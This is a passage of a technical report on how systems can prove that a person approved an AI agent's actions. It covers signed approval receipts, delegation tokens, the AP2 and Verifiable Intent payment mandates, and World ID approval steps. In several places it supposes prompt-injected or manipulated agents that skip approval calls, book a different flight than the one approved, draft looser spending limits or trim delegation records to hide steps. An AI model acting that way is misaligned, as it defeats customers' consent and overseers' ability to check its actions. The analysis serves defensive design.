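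Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could even trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. The rest may have complete logs of valid credentials and still not know whose task an agent was working on.

### The fields of a useful record

The table lists the fields that a record of the leaflet payment should contain, and which of the six claims behind "a human approved this" each field supports.

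| Field | What it adds | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Approver's key, with evidence of its registration | A way to verify the signature and connect it to a customer | The right key signed; it was the account holder |
| Presence and verification results | Whether someone touched the device and passed its check | Someone was at the device; it was the account holder |
| Device attestation | A reason to believe those results | The same two claims |
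| Exact action | Amount, account number and reference, in canonical form | The signature covers this action |
| Nonce, time and expiry | A link to one request and a short period | The signature covers this action, once |
| What the screen displayed | The text, or a hash of it | The person saw the action |
| Policy applied | Which rule required approval, and from whom | None directly, but it helps show that the approver had authority |
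| Outcome | Whether the person approved or refused, and whether anyone used the approval | None directly, but it connects the approval to what happened next |

No field supports the last claim, that the person understood the action and wanted it.

A field is also weak evidence if the bank can fill it in afterwards. The customer's signature should cover the action, the displayed text, the expiry time and the policy. The outcome is known only after the customer signs, so somebody else has to sign it. Refusals should be signed too, since a customer who rejected a payment of 4,800 euros would want to prove it if the bank paid anyway.

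Several people are drafting formats for signed approval records. *Authorization Evidence Chains* (Schrock, 2026) lists signed receipts for delegation, policy decisions and human approval, among others.

### EP authorization receipts

The EMILIA Protocol (EP) matches the table most closely. Schrock, who works for the company that develops it, submitted it as an individual Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF has not adopted or endorsed this one.

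EP has an operator, which runs the approval service, and one or more approvers, who hold their own keys. An approval goes as follows:

1. The operator hashes the canonical form of the action.
2. For each approver, it builds a "context" containing that hash, a hash of the exact policy version, the agent's name, the relying party's address, a nonce and an expiry time. In the draft's example, a wire transfer of 2.4 million dollars, the approvers have 15 minutes.
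3. Each approver's passkey signs with the hash of the context as its challenge. The authenticator must verify the user.
4. The relying party checks the signatures, marks the approval as used and carries out the action.
5. The operator puts the action, the contexts, the signatures and the "used" entry into a receipt and adds it to an append-only log.

Anyone who has the receipt can recompute the hashes, verify the signatures, and confirm that enough different people signed and that the agent was not one of them. They don't need a network connection or the operator's help, but they do need trustworthy copies of the log's public key and the directory that connects approvers' keys to names.

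A dishonest operator can't forge the signature of an approver who holds their own key, but if it controls the directory, it can register its own key under that approver's name. Schrock therefore wants the approvers' organisation to sign the directory, or a second party to confirm each new key. This suits a company whose employees approve transfers. But in the leaflet example, the bank keeps the list of its customers' keys, so an outsider would have to trust that list or find other evidence of how the customer registered.

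Some operators hold the signing keys themselves and sign for approvers who have logged in. EP requires a label on receipts signed this way, because they show only that the operator claims to have received approval.

Schrock calls a false display "the gravest risk in this protocol". The software that asks for the signature must build its prompt from the action it hashed, but an ordinary receipt doesn't prove that it did. The signed data can also include a hash of the displayed content, which is optional unless a relying party requires it. With that hash, a checker can confirm that the content matched the action, but not that it appeared on the screen or that anyone read it.

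The final entry shows that one relying party used the approval once. It doesn't prove that the money arrived, and it doesn't rule out that another service with a separate database accepted the same approval.

EP is still immature. Its three main verification programs give the same results but come from one repository. A fourth, by a separate author, passed 164 tests from an older test set in July 2026. The formal models of the approval process leave out the passkey challenge, the directory and the log. The reference software also doesn't yet apply EP's main defence against a dishonest operator, a rule that downgrades receipts when the operator alone signed the directory.

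### Human Delegation Provenance

An EP receipt covers one action, so it doesn't show how the customer's "Deal with this invoice" became a payment order, possibly after several agents passed the task along. *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes a token that records these steps. It is also an individual draft, and Dalugoda works for the company behind the protocol.

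The token starts with the customer's request, preferably in the customer's own words, and any limits they set. Each agent that handles the task then adds a "hop" with its name, the time and a summary of how it understood the task. The first hop might read "Check the invoice and arrange payment", and the second "Pay 4,800 euros to the printing firm". An auditor can compare the hops to find where an amount changed.

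Let *s*₀ be the signature on the original request and *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on the signed hops. The signature on hop *n* is:

*s*ₙ = Sign(issuer's key, [*s*₀, *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ₋₁, *h*ₙ without its signature])

Each signature covers everything before it, so altering or removing a hop in the middle invalidates all later signatures. But an agent could remove hops from the end to hide what its helpers did, because the shorter token would still be valid. To address this, Dalugoda proposes that the receiving service keep an authenticated receipt with a hash of the complete token it received.

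The formula also shows that one issuer signs every hop. The agents sign nothing, so a hop doesn't prove that the agent it names knew about it. Surapani and colleagues say HDP provides non-repudiation for each hop, but this applies only to the issuer's key. The issuer can be the customer or a company's system acting for the customer, and in the second case the customer may not have signed anything. Such a token is still one party's account of events, but it is better than an ordinary log because the company can't change it without contradicting copies that others hold.

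HDP's purpose changed this year, and it is now only for audits. The original paper, *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026), came out in March and had agents verify the token before they acted. The October draft forbids services from using the token to allow or refuse anything, after a reviewer warned that this would create a second access control system alongside the real one. Dalugoda also warns that an action's presence in the record doesn't prove that the person approved it, so the bank would need a separate approval for the payment.

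### The Agent Authenticator

The Agent Authenticator, Ganesan's design from November 2026, replaces a passkey's presence and verification flags with separate flags for the mandate and for human approval. A program outside the agent's control holds the agent's keys in secure hardware, sets the flags and signs each request to a service. The approval flag must come with a human's passkey signature over a hash of the signed data, which an outsider can check instead of relying on the flag.

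The program also writes a record each time it signs or refuses a request, using a separate key and linking the records in a hash chain. Every request to a service includes the latest hash, so the bank and the mail provider each hold evidence of what the log contained at that moment. If someone later rewrites the log, its hashes will no longer match the ones those services hold. An administrator can still switch the program off, but if the program sent signed messages at regular intervals, missing messages would reveal the shutdown.

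The outcome in these records is the program's decision, such as refusing a request outside the mandate. The program writes the outcome when it signs, before the bank acts, so a full history of the payment also needs information from the bank.

### Older consent receipts

Privacy specialists developed consent receipts well before AI agents needed approvals. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group, published a specification in 2018, and the standards bodies ISO and IEC followed in 2023 with TS 27560, which describes how to structure a consent record. These receipts record which organisation may process which personal data, for what purpose, and under which privacy notice.

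Consent receipts are weak evidence that someone approved a payment. The organisation that wants the data normally issues the receipt, the person doesn't have to sign it with their own key, and the consent covers ongoing use of the data rather than one specific action. But the person gets a copy, which is worth imitating because a customer with their own copy of an approval record doesn't have to ask the bank for evidence against the bank.

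### Proof of the key and proof of consent

Surapani and colleagues divide non-repudiation into two levels. Key-level non-repudiation means nobody can credibly deny that a particular private key produced a signature, and ordinary cryptography achieves this reliably. Intent-level non-repudiation means a person cannot credibly deny having understood and wanted a particular effect, and none of the three designs achieves this. Schrock removed claims of legal non-repudiation from the EP draft in an earlier revision, and now describes signatures as attributing an approval to a key.

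Adding more signatures does not prove that an agent's action matched what the customer meant. Suppose the customer signs the request "Deal with this invoice" and the agent signs a payment of 4,800 euros. Both signatures are valid, but the language model made a mistake when it turned the request into an amount. The system could also sign the model's output, hash the invoice it read and log the time of each step. These would all be evidence about the data, but the data never included what the customer meant by "deal with", so there is nothing to compare the payment with.

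When the customer signs the exact payment, the agent has nothing left to interpret. The signature doesn't prove that the customer understood what they signed, as the forged invoice example showed.

To narrow the gap, Surapani and colleagues suggest either asking a person before each important action or proving mathematically that the action falls within the original instruction. Proof can work for an instruction like "pay these three suppliers up to 500 euros each", which a program can check. For "deal with this invoice", somebody first has to translate the instruction into precise limits, which may not match what the customer meant.

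### Lost, cancelled and stolen keys

Records may have to last for years, and the customer will probably have replaced their phone in that time. *Long-Term, Crypto-Agile Preservation of Authorization Evidence (EP-EVIDENCE-RECORD)* (Schrock, 2026) gives examples of five- and six-year retention periods from financial and health regulation.

Losing a private key does little harm to old records, because checking a signature takes only the public key. The bank has to keep every old public key, its validity dates and any report that the matching private key was stolen. Dalugoda requires keeping these for as long as auditors need the records. EP puts evidence of the public key's directory entry into the receipt.

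If the customer cancels a key an hour after using it to approve a payment, the receipt still passes an offline check. That result is right for a dispute about the past, since the key was valid when the customer signed, but a bank would be wrong to rely on it when deciding whether to accept a new payment today. Schrock forbids software to call a receipt "currently valid" based on an offline check.

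Theft of the private key is harder to deal with, because the thief can sign a new approval and date it last year. In a revision dated 16 August 2026, Schrock added that ordinary signatures and the signer's own timestamp can't show that a receipt is older than the theft. The same weakness lets a dishonest customer who regrets a payment publish the key and blame a thief. To settle either case, the bank needs a third party's evidence of when the approval was signed, or a forward-secure key. Such a key changes at intervals and its earlier versions are destroyed, so someone who steals today's version can't use it to sign an approval dated last year. Ganesan plans to use one for the Agent Authenticator's log.

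### Trusted time and public logs

A time-stamping authority can provide that evidence. The bank sends it a hash of the record, and the authority returns a signed statement containing the hash and the time. The procedure has been an internet standard, RFC 3161, since 2001. The stamp shows that the record existed by the stated time, if the authority's clock was right. It doesn't show that the approval was genuine, but a thief who steals the key in 2028 can't get a stamp dated 2026.

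An append-only public log does a similar job for many records at once. The log's operator hashes the records in pairs, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one value, the root, is left, and signs it. To prove that the log contains a particular record, the operator supplies the hashes needed to get from that record to the root. The log in the EP draft's example has 90,210 records, so each proof needs at most 17 hashes. An EP receipt includes these hashes and the signed root, so a checker doesn't need access to the log.

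The log's operator could cheat by keeping two validly signed versions, one for the customer that includes the customer's refusal and one for the auditor that omits it. Schrock proposes having independent witnesses sign each root they see. A single witness can't detect the fraud because it may have seen only one version, but several witnesses can by comparing the roots they signed. SCITT, an IETF architecture for public logs that both Schrock and Ganesan can use, accepts signed statements of any kind without checking whether they are true.

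The cryptography itself also ages. Schrock proposes adding a new timestamp, with a stronger algorithm, before the old algorithm breaks. If *T* is a timestamp and *r* the record, the chain starts like this:

*a*₁ = *T*(SHA-256(*r*)), *a*₂ = *T*(SHA-384(*a*₁))

Nobody can tell from the chain alone whether the second stamp came in time, so the archive has to follow developments in cryptography. The construction also seems to have a gap, because the second stamp covers the first stamp but not the record. If someone later learned to create a different record with the same SHA-256 hash, the chain would fit both records. Hashing the record again with the stronger algorithm at each renewal would prevent this.

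### The privacy cost of keeping proof

A person's full set of approval records shows whom they pay and write to, what they buy and what they refused. Surapani and colleagues point out that a complete agent log may also contain the task and any personal data the agent retrieved, which makes it a valuable target for thieves. EP lets an agent attach a short explanation of why it is asking for approval. Schrock warns that this explanation could put confidential details into a record designed to be kept for years and shared between organisations.

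Publishing only hashes in a public log partly protects an order's contents. Someone who suspects that the customer paid the printing firm 480 euros could still hash likely versions of the order until one matches. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this, as long as that value stays secret. EP allows adding such a value for sensitive fields like account numbers.

Deletion conflicts with the purpose of the record. Nobody can remove an entry from an append-only log, and if the customer's name is removed from an HDP token, nobody can check the token's main signature. Dalugoda suggests putting a meaningless identifier in the token and keeping the list of real names elsewhere, so that the company can destroy the list. The company can also encrypt the stored records and later destroy the key. Either method can protect the customer's privacy, but it also destroys evidence. After the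 company destroys the list, the signature on the 480-euro payment still verifies, but nobody can show who approved the payment.

Device attestation raises a separate problem because it can let different services recognise the same hardware. Ganesan proposes sending services only a general security level, which he expects to solve part of the problem, but the bank would then have less detail about the device to show in a dispute.

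## How do payment systems prove that the buyer approved?

When an agent buys something with a card, the shop, its payment processor, the card network and the bank that issued the card all rely on the customer's approval.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is meant to give each company evidence that it can check for itself. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the agent presents it to the shop. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the companies that handle the money. Either mandate can be closed, which authorises one finished purchase, or open, which sets limits for a purchase that the agent hasn't put together yet.

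Older articles use different names. In 2025, AP2 had an intent mandate for purchases made while the customer was absent and a cart mandate for a basket the customer had approved. It also had a payment mandate, used mainly to inform the card network that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present. Roughly, the intent mandate became the open form and the cart mandate became the closed checkout mandate.

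The specification divides the work into five roles, and one company can play several of them. The shopping agent finds the goods and fills the basket. The merchant sells them, and its payment processor collects the money. The credential provider, for example a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment. The trusted surface is the screen on which the customer reads and approves a mandate. A language model may run any role except the trusted surface, and ordinary code must do all the checking. These rules exist because AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model in the system as a possible attacker.

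### A purchase with the customer present

AP2 is designed for online checkouts, not emailed invoices, so suppose the customer asks the agent to order 5,000 leaflets from the printing firm's online shop.

1. The agent fills the basket. The firm sends back a signed checkout *J*, which contains the goods, the price of 480 euros and the firm's terms.
2. The agent drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain the hash *h* = H(*J*).
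3. The trusted surface shows the customer both drafts, checks a fingerprint or something similar, and signs them.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the firm. The firm confirms that *h* matches the checkout it signed, then starts the payment.
6. The processor confirms that the token is for this checkout. The firm and the processor each return a signed receipt.

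The customer approves the final basket, including the goods and the firm's terms, which is more than the amount and payee that European dynamic linking requires. The firm signs the offer before the customer does, so if it later delivers 2,000 leaflets or demands 600 euros, the customer has the firm's signature on a different offer.

No single company needs to see everything:

| Who checks | What it learns about the purchase | What it confirms |
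|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Goods, price and terms | The mandate is for the checkout it signed, and the goods are within any limits |
| Credential provider, and sometimes the card network | Payee, amount and card | The mandate is valid, and the payment is within any limits |
| Payment processor | Payee, amount and the hash *h* | The payment belongs to this checkout |

The credential provider sees the hash of the basket but not the basket. To keep anyone from guessing the contents from the hash, AP2 requires the firm to use a signature that contains randomness, and the hash covers that signature too.

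This is good for privacy, but it means the credential provider can't tell whether the agent bought leaflets or gift cards, and has to leave that check to the firm. An honest firm has a reason to make the check, since the checkout mandate is its main evidence if the customer complains. A dishonest firm could skip the check and still get paid, although it would have no valid mandate to produce if the customer later disputed the payment.

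### Whose key signs, and on what screen

An AP2 mandate can be signed with the customer's own key or with the key of the company that provides the agent. In the first case, an issuer such as a bank gives the customer's wallet a digital credential with its own key, and the wallet signs after the customer agrees. In the second, the company shows the mandate in its own app and signs it.

The second arrangement is simpler because the customer doesn't need a credential. But the printing firm then has only the agent company's word that the customer approved anything, much as it would with an EP receipt that the operator signed on an approver's behalf. AP2 is meant to provide "non-repudiable" proof of what the user intended, but in this arrangement only the company is unable to deny its signature, because the customer never signed anything. The documentation mentions passkeys and hardware-attested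 keys as other possible ways to sign, but doesn't define how they would work.

AP2's examples of a trusted surface include a wallet app, the card issuer's app, a browser, a phone's operating system and a part of the shopping agent's own app that doesn't use a language model. A browser dialog like the one in Secure Payment Confirmation is harder for an agent to alter than a screen in the agent's own app. But the firm can't easily tell which kind the customer used, because the mandates have no required field that describes the screen, so the firm has to trust whoever issued the credential or provides the agent.

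Even a reliable screen can show the wrong information. In the documentation's example of a wallet request to buy a $150 rabbit, the agent supplies one object with the text to display and another with the mandates to sign. Both contain the price. If a wallet displayed the first object without comparing it with the second, the buyer would see a prompt written by the agent, and such prompts did badly in the ASU experiments.

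### A purchase while the customer is away

Now suppose the customer doesn't want to keep checking the price, so they tell the agent to order 5,000 leaflets, matt or glossy, from either of two printers once the price falls to 500 euros or less.

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks it should buy and drafts the open mandates. They list the two products and the two shops, allow one order, cap the price at 500 euros and expire after a week. They also contain the agent's public key.
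2. The trusted surface shows the limits to the customer and signs the mandates after the customer agrees. The customer leaves.
3. On Thursday, the agent finds matt leaflets at the printing firm for 480 euros, and the firm signs the checkout.
4. The agent drafts the closed mandates and signs them with its own key.
5. The firm and the credential provider make the usual checks and also test the purchase against the limits.

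For an open mandate *O* with limits *c*₁ to *c*ₖ and a closed mandate *P*, the check passes only if all of these hold:

- the signature on *O* is valid
- the signature on *P* is valid under the agent's key in *O*
- *P* contains the hash of *O*
- *c*ᵢ(*P*) = 1 for every limit *c*ᵢ

The second condition stops a thief who copies the open mandate from using it without the agent's key. The third stops anyone from pairing the purchase with another mandate that has looser limits.

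The agent reveals only the parts of the customer's limits that a company needs to check. The company learns that it was on the customer's list, but not which of its rivals were. If the company can't tell whether the basket meets a limit, it can return an error that brings the customer back to approve the final basket personally.

AP2 has standard limits for items, shops, amounts, cards, dates and repeat purchases, and others can define new ones. Software must treat any limit it doesn't recognise as failed. This is safe, but it makes new limits hard to introduce. For example, a customer who adds "only if I can return the item" can buy automatically only from shops whose software recognises that limit.

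### Is permission in advance an approval?

The two purchases leave similar-looking records, but the records prove different things.

| | Customer present | Customer away |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer approved | This basket at this price | The limits, and this agent's key |
| Who approved the final basket | The customer | The agent |
| What a valid record shows | Someone passed the trusted surface's check for this purchase | Someone passed that check for the limits, and the purchase is within them |
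| What remains open | Whether the customer read and understood the basket | Whether the customer read the limits, and whether they wanted this choice |

In the second case, the customer approved a set of possible purchases *L*, and the record shows that the actual purchase *p* is in *L*. AP2 describes the limits as a way to verify that a purchase matches the user's intent, but they do this only to the extent that they are precise. If approval means agreeing to one specific action, an open mandate is a delegation with unusually good evidence. The customer can't credibly claim that the agent had no authority to spend 480 euros on leaflets, but they can still say they would have chosen the glossy ones.

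How much this matters depends on how large *L* is. In a sample in AP2's documentation, the user authorises one pair of limited-edition sneakers in one size, from one shop, for at most $200, within one hour. The agent pays $199. It only had to decide exactly when to buy, so it seems fair to treat the mandate as approval of that purchase. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) gives a much looser example, a tennis racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop. If the limits allow any racket in the shop, the customer's signature is little evidence that they wanted the one the agent bought.

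The agent also drafts the limits, so a mistaken or manipulated agent can ask for more room than the customer intended. An overly high limit is probably harder to notice than a wrong price. To someone who ordered 480 euros' worth of leaflets, a bill for 4,800 euros looks wrong, but a limit of 5,000 euros might look like a generous margin. The item list has a similar weakness, because each entry has a title for people to read and a product number, and the shop's check uses only the number. A correct title next to the wrong number would look fine to the customer.

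Limits can match a customer's request and still omit the conditions under which the customer would want to be asked. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents, distinguishes purchases that an agent should make automatically, confirm first or not make at all. It considers four factors: whether the evidence about the product settles the customer's stated concern, whether the purchase can be undone, how the price compares with the customer's ceiling, and whether the purchase is actually urgent. AP2's standard limits include a maximum price but nothing about returns. A customer who sets a limit of 500 euros may be happy for the agent to spend 300 without asking, but want to be consulted before it spends 499 on something that can't be returned. The benchmark's judgments come from people playing assigned customers, not from real shoppers, so it is more useful for identifying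 what limits can miss than for measuring what customers want.

### Verifiable Intent

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and introduced it in March 2026. According to Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, AP2 defines how the parties create and share a customer's consent, and Verifiable Intent defines how they prove it. The two are meant to work together, but Verifiable Intent can also work with other payment protocols.

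It links statements by the card's issuer, the customer and the agent:

| Layer | Who signs | Main contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The issuer or another credential provider | Last four digits of the card, and the public key of the customer's device | About a year |
| 2, customer present | The customer's device | The final basket and payment | About 15 minutes |
| 2, customer away | The customer's device | The limits, and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
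| 3, customer away only | The agent | The final basket and payment | About 5 minutes |

Layers 1 and 2 each contain the key needed to check the signature on the next layer. To check the agent's leaflet purchase on Thursday, the printing firm verifies the agent's signature on layer 3 with the agent's key in layer 2, then layer 2 with the device key in layer 1, and layer 1 with the issuer's public key. If the firm trusts the issuer, it doesn't have to know or trust the company behind the agent. Layer 3 has two parts, one for the card network and one for the shop, and both contain the same hash so that someone can match them later.

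This is better evidence than a mandate signed by the agent's provider, because the customer's own device has to sign. But the first layer is only as reliable as the issuer's check when it accepted that device key, and Mastercard's specification doesn't cover enrolment or key management. A limit that lasts 30 days also lets the agent use a permission that the customer may have forgotten. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish the task.

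Software can enforce the limits on the amount, the payee and the shop. Details such as the product's name, brand, colour and size only provide context. *RAILS* (2026), which proposes a system for settling agents' transactions, gives the example of a buyer who needs a 100-watt charger of a particular model and allows the agent to spend up to $60 at approved shops. The agent finds that model for $45 at an approved shop. The purchase passes every signature and limit check, but the credential doesn't contain the wattage requirement, so it can't help show whether the buyer got the right charger. *RAILS* adds a separate statement of what counts as a successful purchase, and a check on what the shop delivered.

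### Would mandates reduce disputes?

Supporters mainly argue that different parties can check this evidence for themselves. Kaushik says that issuers, networks and shops could each verify what a customer authorised without relying on one company's private logs, and that disputes would be easier to resolve.

Suppose the customer tells their bank that they never ordered leaflets. Under AP2, the firm can supply the checkout mandate and its receipt, and the credential provider can supply the payment mandate and its receipt. Whoever decides the dispute recomputes the hash of the signed checkout, confirms that both mandates contain it, and matches each receipt to its mandate. If everything matches, neither the firm nor the bank can have changed the order afterwards. AP2 leaves others to decide how these records are stored and used in disputes, and it doesn't determine who bears the loss.

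Some companies expect more than this. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* quotes an executive at the payment company Fiserv as saying that Verifiable Intent lets merchants "proactively reduce fraud, strengthen dispute outcomes, and maintain customer trust". This is a forecast by a company in the business, and no data supports it yet. Better evidence should make it harder for a customer to deny an order they approved in person, and harder for a shop to charge for one that nobody approved. But a customer who was absent when the agent placed the order may well complain that it chose badly, and a valid open mandate doesn't resolve that complaint.

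Once these checks succeed, the mandates are evidence of what the trusted surface signed. AP2's specification also goes too far in calling them evidence of what the user saw. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of whether shops' websites are ready for agents, says that mandates are strong evidence for the facts signed in them but don't show that the basket matched the person's request. Kodathala and colleagues cite an analysis by Aviv and others that reaches a similar conclusion about AP2's signatures, and say that a trustworthy display closes only part of the gap. They also cite a formal analysis by Jiang and others, which found consistency problems in AP2 and three other payment protocols.

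AP2 also depends on two other protocols, one for messages between agents and one for connecting agents to tools. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis, warns that flaws in either can carry over into AP2.

### Keeping count of what the agent has spent

The customer in the second example allowed one order. The agent could still buy from both printers, and each shop would see a valid mandate for a single order within the limits. To prevent this, AP2 forbids the agent to present an open mandate again until it has a signed receipt showing that the last attempt failed. This rule relies on the agent to comply, although AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker. The documentation therefore suggests that ordinary code, outside the language model's control, should check each purchase before signing it with the agent's key. The credential provider, the network and the processor may reject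 a second purchase, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

Budgets are harder still. Suppose the customer lets the agent order printing whenever it runs low, up to a total of *B* = 1,000 euros. The *n*th purchase is allowed only if:

*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ ≤ *B*

A company can check the signature and the price of one purchase from the mandates alone. To check that the purchase is within the budget, it also needs the amount of every earlier purchase. A credential provider that handles all the payments could keep the total. If the customer allows two cards from different providers, neither provider sees the total.

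Integrators have to build this tracking themselves, and some haven't yet. Farigate is a gateway that checks AP2 mandates. It records budgets and repeat-purchase limits in its evidence but lists enforcing them as future work. A record from such a system could contain a signed budget of 1,000 euros even though nothing stopped the agent from spending 1,500.

The documentation could also lead to simpler mistakes. It defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents, and its sample mandate correctly uses 20,000 for $200. But the example beside the definition gives a maximum of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. An integrator who followed that example could set a maximum price that is wrong by a factor of 100.

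EMVCo (2026), the body that manages the EMV standards for card payments, released a draft framework in September that addresses the counting problem. It proposes shared "Intent Services", where companies could register a customer's permission and look up its current state. EMVCo says these would complement Verifiable Intent for recurring purchases, cumulative budgets and what happens after a sale. A shared total would let the second printer see that the agent had already used the permission. It would also create another record of what people buy, and payments would depend on another service being online and its operator being honest.

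### Standardisation and live use

The FIDO Alliance announced in April 2026 that Google had contributed AP2 and Mastercard had contributed Verifiable Intent. Its Payments Technical Working Group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is reviewing and developing both. A new Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group covers more broadly how people delegate actions to agents, including how to distinguish actions started by a user from those started by an agent. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired it at launch.

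A common standard is more likely with these companies in the same groups, though they also have an interest in what it requires of them. Neither group seems to have published a finished specification yet. In September, the Alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that it was still unresolved who or what is behind an agent's transaction and how to confirm this.

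Probably few live payments carry mandates, though the exact number is unclear. For developers who want to use AP2 today, its documentation provides links to code samples that imitate payment providers. According to the documentation, AP2 is expected to become critical in the near future, when people really delegate purchases. In March, Mastercard planned to add Verifiable Intent to Agent Pay, its service for purchases by agents, in the following months. In October, merchants, issuers and networks still didn't routinely exchange information about what a consumer had authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

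The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which handles purchases inside Google's AI Mode and Gemini, offers AP2 as an optional extension, so shops can choose whether to use it. Once a shop and an agent's platform both support the extension, the shop must refuse any order without a checkout mandate, so an agent can't avoid the check by leaving the mandate out. Other protocols compete with UCP and AP2, and PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single one will win. A printing firm that wants evidence from every customer's agent may therefore have to support several kinds of mandate. For orders that come without a mandate it supports, the firm will have only its ordinary order log.

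## How could a platform prove that a person approved a post or message?

An email has no price for a card network to check, but people still rely on it. In the leaflet example, the printing firm marks the bill as settled when the confirmation email arrives, so it may want to know whether the customer approved the email or the agent sent it without being asked.

A platform that vouches for "a real person" could mean any of four things:

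1. A person owns the account.
2. A person was present recently.
3. A person approved this text.
4. A person wrote this text.

Evidence of approval supports only the third claim. The first claim can be true of an account that an agent runs all day. For example, Base offers a service that proves the owner of a cryptocurrency wallet also owns an account on X, Instagram or TikTok, and the proof is the same whoever writes the posts. A signature probably can't prove the fourth claim, since people can paste in a chatbot's text and sign it. Some platforms don't require it to be true. Using AI to write posts or comments doesn't break Reddit's policies, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026).

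### Reddit's checks on suspicious accounts

Reddit announced a new bot policy on 25 March 2026, under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", according to PPC Land. Automated accounts that follow the rules get an "[App]" label. Other accounts that behave like bots may have to show that a person is behind them. Posting speed is one possible trigger, according to Biometric Update. TechYes' *Reddit human verification bots crackdown* (2026) quotes Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, listing "web agents" among the kinds of automation that could trigger a check.

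Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the checks will be rare and will rely on passkeys and Face ID for now. Reddit may restrict an account that fails. In an earlier interview, quoted in Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem*, Huffman said that Face ID and Touch ID "require a human presence", which fairly describes the second claim.

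Reddit's check applies to an account rather than to each post. Suppose the customer's agent posts about the new leaflets so quickly that Reddit asks for a check. The customer passes it with a fingerprint, and the agent goes on posting. Reddit then has good evidence that someone was there at that moment, but no evidence that they had read any of the posts. This suits Reddit's purpose, which, according to Slashdot, Huffman described as confirming "there is a person behind the account, not who that person is".

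Some agent products ask a person to approve individual messages. Gumloop's *Human in the loop* describes an approval card that can appear before an agent sends an email, but the card doesn't give the mail provider or the printing firm any proof of approval.

### World's approval step for agents

World (formerly Worldcoin), a company co-founded by Sam Altman, issues a credential called World ID to people after a device called an Orb scans their irises. The credential is meant to show that its holder is a unique human without revealing their name. In April 2026 the company announced integrations with Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder and others, although it has struggled to convince everyday internet users to sign up, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). World also announced a way for developers to add human verification to an agent's work.

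The software is a package called human-in-the-loop. If the developer of the customer's agent used it for the confirmation email, it would work roughly as follows, based on the instructions from Worldcoin:

1. The agent calls an approval tool and supplies a short summary, such as "Send the printing firm a payment confirmation".
2. The package pauses the agent and creates an "action" string for this approval. By default, this is the identifier of the agent's call to the tool.
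3. The developer's own app displays a button, normally labelled "Verify with World ID".
4. The customer confirms in the World app, which returns a proof tied to the action string.
5. The package has World's server verify the proof, then passes it to the agent, which continues.

The proof therefore covers the request number but not the email. Developers can instead build the action string from a hash of the tool's input. In the sample code, though, that input is the agent's summary, so the email could change without changing the hash. For the hash to cover the email, a developer would have to give the approval tool the complete text.

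Worldcoin's demonstration, an agent that books flights, also has a gap between approval and action. The agent's instructions require it to call the approval tool before it calls the separate booking tool. An agent misled by prompt injection could skip the approval call, or get approval for one flight and book another. To prevent this, the booking tool would have to require a proof that matches the booking.

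Breckenridge and colleagues criticise the World app for showing the person a description that the agent wrote instead of the action. Only the agent's platform displays the action, and the proof doesn't cover the description. They report that an unreleased revision replaces the proof with an ordinary World ID login, which doesn't show the action either. The person normally confirms with a tap, which software can imitate. The app can also compare a live selfie with the image in the credential, but the platform decides whether to request this, and the proof doesn't record whether it happened. Under a draft specification, a key in the phone's hardware would sign the result of the comparison.

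Adding the missing link to the text is easier than fixing the display. World ID requests can contain a second field, the "signal", and in an older guide to voting, Worldcoin recommends putting the contents of a vote there. A developer could put the hash of an email there instead. In PoHI, a small project that uses World ID to approve software changes, each approval request is for one specific change, which is close to what a platform would need for a post.

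Proving that some human approved an action also doesn't prove that the customer did. Worldcoin's *Incognito Actions*, another older document, describes an identifier that is unique to each combination of user, app and action. By default, the package uses a new action string every time, so the identifier should also be new, and the developer can't use it to tell whether two approvals came from the same person. The developer would need some other way to link the World ID to the account. A passkey is linked to the account when the customer registers it.

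### AgentKit

*Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* (Snow, 2026) describes World's other product for agents, AgentKit, as a toolkit that lets verified people delegate their identity to agents. AgentKit has no step for approving individual actions.

The person registers a cryptocurrency wallet once in AgentBook, a public register that links wallets to people whom an Orb has verified. The agent can then sign its requests with the wallet's key. Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity* describes this as proof that an agent is "operating on behalf of a verified human". Browserbase uses this proof to decide which agents may use some of its browsers.

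AgentLair (2026), an email service for agents, uses this kind of proof to set prices. An agent attaches its signed proof when it sends an email, and AgentLair looks up the wallet. If a verified human is behind it, three emails beyond the normal free limit are free, and each one after that costs one cent. The person may never have seen the text, so the proof doesn't establish that they approved it. AgentKit is useful for stopping one person from posing as a thousand customers, but the printing firm shouldn't treat the delegation it provides as approval.

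### A design for the confirmation email

The mail provider could get evidence of the third claim by treating the email much as the bank treats a payment order. The design below combines existing methods and is not a product.

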